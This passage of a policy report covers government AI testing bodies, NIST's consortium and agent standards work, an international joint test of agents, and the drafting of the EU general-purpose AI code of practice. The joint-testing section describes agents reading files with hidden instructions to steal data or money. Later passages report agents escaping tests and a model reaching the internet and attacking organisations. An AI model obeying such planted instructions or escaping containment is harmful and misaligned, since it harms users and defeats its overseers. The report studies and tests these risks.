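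Other public bodies have legal powers that the testers lack. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. One is the Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose remit covers the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act. It makes sense for such a body, rather than a laboratory, to decide whether an employer has broken the law.

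This is a good argument for dividing the work, but it assumes the regulators can do their share, and they told MPs they lacked resources. They also usually encounter an AI system only after it is in use. If a recruitment tool rejects too many women, a regulator may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the employer's data or in the general-purpose model underneath. A fault in the model may also affect many other products.

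Smith's own research shows that testers can measure some of these faults directly. She and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared ChatGPT's responses to ten varieties of English. When the text was in neither standard American nor standard British English, comprehension was 9% lower, demeaning content 25% worse and stereotyping 19% worse. On this evidence, discrimination is as "demonstrable" a risk as many on the centre's list, and measuring it consistently is the kind of work NIST exists to do.

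The American case gives little support to the idea that a narrow remit might protect a testing body from political arguments about what counts as bias. NIST dropped fairness from its terms, and the White House still took closer control of the centre's staff.

The better course is to keep the core task narrow and have the testers help the regulators. The testers could share methods and let a regulator's experts examine a model with them, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would still decide what the law requires, but with better evidence.

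### Four roles for civil society

Civil society groups can play at least four roles with a government testing body. As advisers, they comment on its plans while officials can still change them. As sources of evidence about harm, they bring cases and data from the people affected. As independent critics, they publicly dispute claims by companies or officials. As watchdogs, they examine the testing body itself, including who influences it and whether it keeps its promises.

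| Role | What a group needs | What the consortium allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Early drafts, and staff with time to read them | This was its main purpose |
| Source of evidence about harm | Officials who want evidence from outside the laboratory | Some room in 2023, less since NIST dropped fairness and socio-technical methods |
| Independent critic | Freedom to publish | Members can still criticise AI companies, but since 2026 not the consortium |
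| Watchdog | Records, and freedom to publish | Almost nothing |

Groups with evidence of harm may do better outside the consortium. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights received more than 70 written submissions, and its witnesses included campaigners. Neither the submitters nor the witnesses had to sign a research contract or prove technical expertise.

Groups outside the consortium have done much of the watchdog work in the United States. Protect Democracy, which sued to obtain the secret testing framework, was not among the consortium's first members, though the Federation of American Scientists was. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages the federation's work on AI, told the Associated Press in November that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in institutions such as the centre. Her comments were about the centre, so the consortium's rules might not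 have covered them even if the federation had signed the new agreement.

Joining is also a greater burden for a small group, relative to its size, than for a large company. NIST does not pay for members' time. Someone with authority to bind the organisation must sign the contract, which usually means that a lawyer should read it first. The contract must name everyone who takes part, even informally or briefly, and a new person cannot start until NIST has completed an amendment. If an employee leaves, a large company can send someone else, but a charity with one technical expert would drop out until it had hired a replacement and the amendment was complete. People without an organisation cannot join.

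NIST could reduce these burdens without paying consortium members directly. It already gives grants to universities and could fund civil society research in the same way. It could also publish the task groups' drafts and minutes and accept comments from anyone, as it does with its guidance on measuring uplift and as the EU did while drafting its code of practice. Small groups could then advise NIST without signing away their right to criticise it.

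## The AI Agent Standards Initiative and the route into international standards

On 17 February 2026 the US centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme of research and consultation that should eventually lead to technical standards for AI agents. Like NIST's consortium, the initiative needs other organisations to complete its work, because neither the centre nor NIST can issue an international standard. Nearly ten months later, the initiative has led to meetings, calls for comment and some voluntary guidance, but no standard.

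### The initiative's three parts

Agents can already work for hours without supervision, writing code, managing email and shopping. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST worries that businesses will hesitate to use agents that are unreliable or cannot work with other software. NIST also wants to protect users, but slow adoption seems to be its main concern.

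NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under each part. For industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, and writes voluntary guidelines that companies can take to standards organisations. NIST also wants Americans to lead the international committees on agents.

The second part covers open-source protocols, which are sets of rules that let programs exchange information. For example, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, lets an agent use other companies' software and data. Developers often write such protocols outside formal standards organisations. NIST looks for whatever stops these protocols from working together, and the US National Science Foundation funds work on their security.

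The third part is research on security and identity. If an agent logs in to a bank with its owner's password, the bank cannot tell whether the owner or the agent made a payment. It also cannot let the agent check a balance while preventing it from sending money. NIST is studying how an agent could prove its identity and how other systems could decide what to let it do.

Much of the early work was consultation. In January the centre had asked for evidence on the security of agents, with replies due by 9 March, and another part of NIST took comments on agent identity until 2 April. The centre also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to AI use in particular sectors, including finance. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions that early participants might shape standards "before they influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions".

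NIST does not appear to have published what people told it in these sessions. Its publications on agents since then have mostly been advice:

- In August, Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, began a series of NIST blog posts on agents' identity. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued it in October.
- Also in October, NIST and two security agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.
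- In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop that more than 400 people had attended in May. It lists future work, such as updating NIST's general guidelines on cyber incidents.

This pace is normal for NIST, which took about two years to write its framework for managing AI risk, but the technology is developing faster. By the end of August, agents had escaped from tests at both OpenAI and the UK institute.

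### How a test becomes a standard

The centre's work on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) has gone further than its work on agents, so it shows the early steps better. In February 2026 the centre and another NIST laboratory published *New Report*, which introduced statistical methods for drawing sounder conclusions from benchmark scores. This was research, and nobody outside NIST had to approve it.

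The centre had also drafted guidance on running benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers shared their findings on how reliably agents behave. The guidance belongs to NIST, which could accept or ignore such comments.

NIST loses control of a document when it goes to a standards organisation. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which had 39 participating countries in 2024. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, so NIST has no vote of its own. A final draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

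| Step | Typical time | What a government safety body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Months to years | Decide everything |
| Draft guidance | 7 to 13 weeks for comments, and up to two years in all | Decide everything, after hearing comments |
| Submission to a standards organisation | About three months for members to vote on a new project | Write the proposal, but not vote on it |
| Committee consensus | About two years | Send experts and editors, but not vote |
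| Publication | A few months, including the final vote | Nothing formal |
| Adoption | No fixed time | Encourage it, while lawmakers and buyers decide whether to require it |

ISO usually estimates that a standard takes about three years from proposal to publication. Research and guidance add to that, so a testing method devised today could take five years to become an international standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) says that committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start sooner.

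In Japan and South Korea, the national standards bodies are part of the government, so the governments vote, but their AI safety institutes still do not. The European Union is not a member of SC 42, though most of its member countries can join individually.

Informal influence can still be considerable. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) lists about 15 international projects that the agency's staff contribute to. NIST supplies the editor for one of them, a proposed common format for reporting AI incidents. An editor turns the committee's comments into the next draft, so members usually argue about wording that the editor chose.

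NIST has also ranked topics by how ready they are for a standard. It considers testing methods urgent and ready, but thinks test datasets need more scientific work, and explaining how a model reaches its answers needs even more. A committee could therefore agree on how to run and report a hacking test years before anyone agrees on which hacking tasks it should include.

### NIST's early drafts

NIST is trying to shorten this route with a pilot project called Zero Drafts. People had told NIST that AI standards were needed quickly and that a much wider range of people should help write them. These aims conflict because each additional group takes time to consult and may raise new objections.

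NIST tries to meet both by consulting widely before the formal procedure starts. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a full draft. After more comments and revision, it submits the draft to a standards organisation as a proposal. The committee then begins with a nearly complete text, which it can change freely.

NIST announced the project in March 2025 and chose two of four possible topics. One draft covers what developers should tell the public about their models and datasets. The other gives a general framework for setting testing aims and choosing methods, without naming particular tests. NIST narrowed the topics partly to avoid overlap with existing standards projects.

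The first full draft, on public documentation, appeared in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September. The draft on testing was still an outline then, a year after NIST had published it. Producing one complete text had taken 16 months from the announcement, and the committee stage had not started. The project will save time only if the committee finishes much faster than usual. Nobody can yet show that the new process saves time, though it was bound to be slow the first time.

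The evidence that it makes participation easier is better. For the testing outline, NIST (2025) accepted marked-up documents, letters and bulleted lists of concerns by email, so someone with one good idea could submit it in an afternoon without spending several years on a committee.

### The network's joint tests

The international network of government AI safety bodies has been doing similar preparatory work. In July 2025 it published the results of its third joint testing exercise, on agents. The aim was more to learn how to test agents than to rank the models.

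| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | Britain |
| Models tested | Two | Two others |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 from two public benchmarks |
| Main question | Do agents behave safely, and can other models judge them? | Which test settings change the result? |

Nine members took part, including Kenya, which wrote new fraud tasks. The United States did not take part, but it attended the directors' meeting where the network presented the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The testers used the US centre's published code to run one of the hacking benchmarks.

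In the first set of tests in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agents worked with simulated tools such as email and file storage. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the remaining tasks, the agent could do damage through carelessness, for example by publishing a file of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

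The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversation, the best results were around 99%, though with different models and tasks. The agents' low scores exaggerate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by not managing to use a tool. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences between languages mean little.

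Two other models judged the work, and people then marked it too. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In one task the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. This matters for any future standard because testers will want to rely on automatic marking, which is much cheaper than human marking.

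In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office changed one setting at a time. Results did not change significantly when they reworded the instructions, removed a single tool, or raised the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words). The choice of benchmark mattered most. Faults in the simulated computers affected between 13% and 40% of the failed tasks, so some scores may have been too low.

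Conflicting reports of one finding also show why careful reporting matters. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that greater randomness in a model's output hurt the performance of Model E but not Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary on the institute's website, reverses the two models. The summary is probably wrong, since the full report supports its version with detailed results, but a tester who read only the summary would have drawn the opposite conclusion about Model E.

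The models used in the 2025 exercise are now old, and some of the practical advice may be out of date. The UK institute warned that more capable models might benefit from a higher token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to complete Zero Energy, so a limit copied from the 2025 exercise could well understate what such a model can do. A standard should therefore explain how to choose a limit rather than specify a number.

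### What the members agreed and left open

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement about evaluations. Most are basic scientific practice. Testers should decide what to measure before they start, describe their methods so others can repeat them, check records of what the model did, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance, because the two need different set-ups. The remaining points concern validity, different languages and cultures, separate reports on each evaluation, and headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

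UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions without an agreed answer:

- Must every test rest on a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
- What should testers do first when they lack time and money?
- How much can they publish without helping someone misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it?

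The agreed points mostly cover how to test, whereas the open questions affect what governments would do with the results. For instance, two institutes could follow all eight points and still disagree about whether a high score on a biology benchmark is concerning, because only one has a theory of how it leads to a weapon.

The network, abbreviated to NAAIMES under its new name, published its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) tells independent evaluators how to choose and run automated tests. It builds on the US centre's draft guidance, whose comment period had closed less than four months earlier. The network's ten members thus based their advice on an American draft before any formal committee had voted on it.

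The document leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Even for the easier topics it covers, it does not explain how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents. Singapore, Canada and France have each published proposals on one of the open questions.

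### Three ways to cooperate on standards

In 2024, Fort considered how safety institutes might help set international standards. She compared three groups of countries by how fast they could respond to new technology, how legitimate others would find them, and how much expertise they would have.

| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, and the EU | High | Low | High | Testing methods and safety thresholds |
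| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for handling incidents, and other ways to build trust |
| All the countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary, and rules that let systems work together |

The Seoul signatories are mostly rich allies of the United States. Fort expected them to agree quickly and to draw on their institutes' research, but thought China and others might reject the result. Standards organisations might also resent losing their leading role. Most institutes would need more staff and a new mandate from their governments.

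The network's July guidance comes closest to this model so far, and it supports Fort's prediction about speed. But it sets no safety thresholds, which were her example of what such a group could achieve. The members are also less united than she assumed. In September the White House tried to delay the UK institute's access to American models, and one of the US centre's stated aims is to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" (NIST, 2026). Countries that compete to sell AI can agree on how to report test scores much more easily than on a minimum score that would keep one country's product off the market.

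A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and might make their competition less dangerous. Other countries would probably follow whatever the two agreed. But the talks would be largely private, without civil society, companies or most other countries. They would also need strong political support, which is missing in Washington. Under its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration aims to use American influence in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence", and the US centre tracks strategic competition with China. The lack of support is a pity, because incidents with agents have made Fort's example more relevant. If a Chinese agent broke into an American company's computers by accident, an agreed way to report and contain the incident could stop either government from treating it as an attack.

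SC 42 already exists and includes countries such as Brazil, India and Rwanda, so its standards have the widest support. It is also the slowest option. Fort notes that its members are general standards bodies with little expertise in advanced AI, and that they consult interested parties in their own countries, which could let companies dominate. Safety institutes could advise them, though in 2024 they had mostly stayed out of this work. NIST's early drafts and its work in SC 42 are a step towards providing such advice.

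Fort thinks all three could operate at once, with a small group developing a standard and then submitting it to SC 42. The benchmark guidance has followed the first part of that route, from the US centre to the network. Neither the centre nor the network appears to have announced a date for the next step.

### Whether governments speed up standards bodies or compete with them

These bodies' work on AI testing overlaps. SC 42 has a series of standards on testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming, while NIST is drafting a testing framework and the network has published a guide to automated tests. A small testing firm would have to read all of them and work out whether they conflict.

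They do not have to conflict. The network's guide refers readers to NIST's draft for more detail, and existing standards cite NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Committees also need the material, because they can settle disagreements between experts about how to test an agent but do not usually run experiments, such as tests in nine languages, to find out who is right. Government bodies can do that research and publish it for anyone to use.

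Competition is more likely over adoption. Government guidance is free and published early, whereas ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards. If companies and regulators have already built their procedures around a government guide, they may ignore a different standard published three years later. But unlike with a formal standard, other countries cannot vote on a guide, and a new administration can rewrite it, as happened when NIST removed fairness from its consortium's terms.

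As well as wanting the committees to work quickly, NIST asks Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". Committees need members who object to bad drafts, but such coalitions could also delay a sound standard that is inconvenient for American companies.

On balance, government bodies complement standards organisations as long as they treat their own guidance as temporary. They could name the formal project that each guide is meant to inform, submit the guide once it has proved useful, and withdraw it when the standard is published. NIST already submits its early drafts once they have proved useful. No committee has yet finished a standard based on this work, so there is no proof that it speeds up standards.

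### What "industry-led" means for everyone else

In American policy, "industry-led" means that private organisations run the process and the government takes part as one of many interested parties. This arrangement does not formally exclude charities, unions or consumer groups, but, as in NIST's consortium, the cost makes it difficult for them to participate, and a standard can take three years of meetings.

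The choice of questions can also favour industry. At its listening sessions, the centre asked what was preventing sectors from adopting AI. A consumer group with evidence that shopping agents overspend could have answered, but only by presenting harm to customers as an obstacle to sales. The network has had a similar bias. Its open questions came out of discussions with AI companies in San Diego, although civil society groups attended its meeting in Seoul the following July.

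NIST's early drafts give these groups a cheap way to contribute, but only before the formal procedure starts. If a group persuades NIST that developers should disclose which languages they tested a model in, a committee could delete that requirement a year later, when the group is no longer involved. NIST's staff could defend it, since they already take part in SC 42.

Fort hopes safety institutes will represent the public interest in this way. NIST is a doubtful representative at present, because its strategy is to promote American AI products, and a disclosure rule might make some of them look worse. Consumer groups would do better to attend the AI standards committees themselves. The European Union helps fund ANEC, an association that represents consumers in European standards work, and the United States could similarly pay for a few public-interest experts to sit on the AI committees.

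## The EU code of practice: a regulator writing rules with companies, academics and civil society

Companies can ignore American guidance on AI without breaking any law, but in the European Union regulators use the equivalent documents to help decide whether a company has complied with the AI Act. Companies and campaigners have therefore argued much harder over the wording of the EU documents. The EU AI Office organised the drafting of the most contested document, the code of practice for general-purpose models, and now enforces the Act's rules for those models.

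### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the new powers. Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

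The AI Office is also entitled to information that British and American testers have to ask for. A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It must also assess and reduce what the Act calls "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come with the abilities of such models.

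The office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and no law to enforce. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

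### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Act describes companies' duties in broad terms, and the code turns them into specific steps. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting in four working groups. One expert was Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the international scientific report on AI risk. The groups covered transparency and copyright, identifying systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance.

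Work began in September 2024. More than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They revised the text after collecting written comments and holding meetings.

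The final version of the code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Even with the delay, the experts finished in about ten months, far faster than a standards committee.

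Because the code was written quickly, some of its meaning had to be settled later. One commitment in the safety chapter requires companies to decide who is responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that the controls work. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment, with a checklist for companies. By then most signatories had been following the code for more than a year.

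### How discrimination became a secondary risk

The fiercest arguments were about copyright and the list of risks that companies must assess. For each risk on the mandatory list, companies must run tests, put safeguards in place and complete paperwork for every advanced model. The table follows one entry, "large-scale, illegal discrimination", through the drafts.

| Version | Status of discrimination | Who asked for it |
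|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A systemic risk that companies must assess | The experts proposed it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but the draft added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" | Not known |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the weaker category | Google and Microsoft |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not one of the four risks that companies must always assess, but an example to consider when they look for others | Civil society groups wanted stronger duties on fundamental rights |

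The final code has four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They are close to the priorities of the British and American testers.

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments, whose representatives on a board had to approve the code. Both companies used identical words to ask for the change in how the code treated discrimination, so they had probably coordinated or copied from a common text. Under the third draft, a company had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group that took part, objected that companies would decide what was foreseeable.

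The companies got what they asked for, but this does not prove that their papers caused the change, because the experts also had a legal reason for it. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. However, the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a biased model with hundreds of millions of users can do more damage than an obscure one. The experts could have defended either choice, so the lobbying may well have mattered.

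The copyright chapter changed in the same direction. For example, an early draft required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, while the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

Civil society groups had also complained that measures against child sexual abuse material were becoming voluntary in the code, and legislators later addressed this concern. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate such material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike the code, the ban does not depend on companies signing it.

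### The complaint of privileged access

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber them, with about 350 other organisations compared with around 30 companies on the reported list of model providers.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the companies had much better access. The AI Office held separate workshops where providers could talk to the experts who led the working groups. The list included fifteen American companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. According to the report's sources, the AI Office had promised to send the minutes to other participants but did not.

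Everyone else attended large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meeting they could not unmute or write comments, only react with emojis. A representative of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on the screen and looked for allies afterwards. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

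The companies may have had a further advantage near the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few American firms had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director and Amin Oueslati works for a think tank that follows the AI Act closely, so they were well placed to know. But their article was an opinion piece and cited no documents or dates.

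The campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. These summaries could influence the draft because the experts could not easily read every submission in full. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

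Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the complaint of privileged access. He denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could contribute on equal terms and through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

His reply does not fit with workshops that only providers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain gave the campaigners a better defence of the Commission. The AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all, so combining wide participation with direct access for companies "could be seen as a compromise". The experts also needed to hear from the people who build the models about which tests are feasible. These are good reasons for separate meetings, but they do not explain why others could not read the minutes, or why the civil society workshop came so late.

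Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources and from groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, but named participants confirmed several of the main points while the drafting was still under way. Civil society groups had unequal access to the European process but were free to complain about it, whereas members of NIST's consortium now have to clear their opinion articles with the agency.

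### Who signed and who refused

The Commission said that a company that signs and follows the code gets a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta did not sign any part of the code.

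Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and in February 2025 it said it would not sign. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reports that Meta was still undecided a day after the code came out in July, although Nemitz and Oueslati treat its earlier objections as proof that its refusal had little to do with the final wording. Later that month its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that it would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act.

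Officials wanted companies to sign the code and had to offer enough to persuade them, which gave the companies bargaining power. One civil society representative told the campaigners that without signatures the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". Reporters Without Borders walked out, while other groups feared that the text would become weaker if they left.

Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could instead have given the code general validity across the EU by a formal decision, and then worried less about who signed. A member of the European Parliament later asked for such a decision, and complained that the code seemed to excuse companies from recording some energy use that the Act requires them to document. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole adequate or inadequate, and could not amend it.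 If that is right, nobody outside the drafting process could correct individual clauses, so fair access to that process mattered even more.

### The slower route through CEN and CENELEC

The Commission also asked Europe's standards organisations to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission asked the committee for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not general-purpose models. The standards cover areas such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

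| | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose models | High-risk AI systems |
| Who writes the text | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Experts appointed by national standards bodies |
| Time to the first finished text | About 10 months | More than three years |
| Role of companies | Comments and separate workshops | Their employees can sit on the committee |
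| Role of the Commission | Organises the drafting and approves the result | Requests standards, observes, and accepts or rejects them |
| Legal effect | One way to show compliance | Presumption of compliance, once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard |

CEN and CENELEC accepted the request in May 2023 and had until April 2025 to finish. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In a newsletter post, Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the number and complexity of the standards, limited resources, and the need for agreement in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

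The European Commission rejected an ISO and IEC standard on how organisations should manage AI, although a suitable international standard could have saved time. In reply to an inquiry by the Ombudsman, it explained that the standard's idea of risk was fundamentally different from the AI Act's. Management standards usually help an organisation deal with threats to its own aims, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. A standard can therefore pass through the whole international procedure and still be of little use to a European regulator.

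The Commission reviewed all the committee's drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to speed up the work. If a draft did well in public consultation, they would publish it without the usual final vote and the committee would deal with comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves months, but a consumer group that finds a fault during the consultation may have to wait until the next version for a correction.

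The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, sets quality management requirements for providers of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then the EU had postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Lawfare notes that the Commission had originally proposed tying the delay to when the standards were ready. A standards committee outside government had therefore contributed to the delay.

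General-purpose models have no harmonised standards yet. The Act allows companies to rely on the code until one exists, so the code the experts wrote in ten months may remain in use for years.

### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders cannot find out who employs the members of JTC 21. Even the Commission can see only a list of which national standards body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct forbids members to reveal, without permission, who said what or whom they represent.

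Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the committee. The European Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of it. The questionnaire is weak evidence because the members described themselves, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. This is why the campaigners had asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

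Consumer and labour organisations have a stronger formal position here than in the United States. EU law recognises four bodies that speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work. All four follow JTC 21:

- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in every working group and receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU.
- The European Trade Union Confederation, for workers, chairs the task group on inclusiveness and receives about €366,000.
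- The Environmental Coalition on Standards mostly observes and receives about €833,000.
- Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced the quality management standard and has received €1.65 million.

The money covers their work on all standards, not just those for AI. They can comment, propose text and lead groups, but only national standards bodies can vote on a standard. The Commission admits that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for them to take part. Even so, the unions' experience shows that a group without a vote can gain influence by chairing meetings and attending them for years.

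The Commission also resisted calls for more openness. EU courts have ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has a right to see them. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect yet, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC, which depend partly on selling standards. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI companies and their expertise.

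The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the committee and reviews its standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and made several suggestions. The Commission is right that companies' engineers must take part, but it could still require them to state their employer. The committee would lose no expertise, and readers could judge a draft better.

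### The scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts to advise the AI Office. The Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of their interests. This rule is stricter than the one for members of JTC 21.

The panel helps the AI Office develop tests and advises it on which models carry systemic risk. Its most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning it can send the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office may then investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company on its behalf, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

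This arrangement gives academics a more definite role than they have in Britain or the United States, where the government body usually decides when to consult them. The Commission would also find it awkward to ignore a public alert, even if it was reluctant to upset a company or the US government. But the panel cannot open an investigation itself, and the Commission chooses the panel's members. The experts also depend on the Commission for confidential information, so they may have trouble spotting a risk in a model that only its developer has seen.

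Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has separately appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A worried employee may be able to tell it more than the panel can about what happens inside a company before release.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

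The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in Europe, reports that providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties on systemic risk.

By then the Commission had two serious incidents to consider. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

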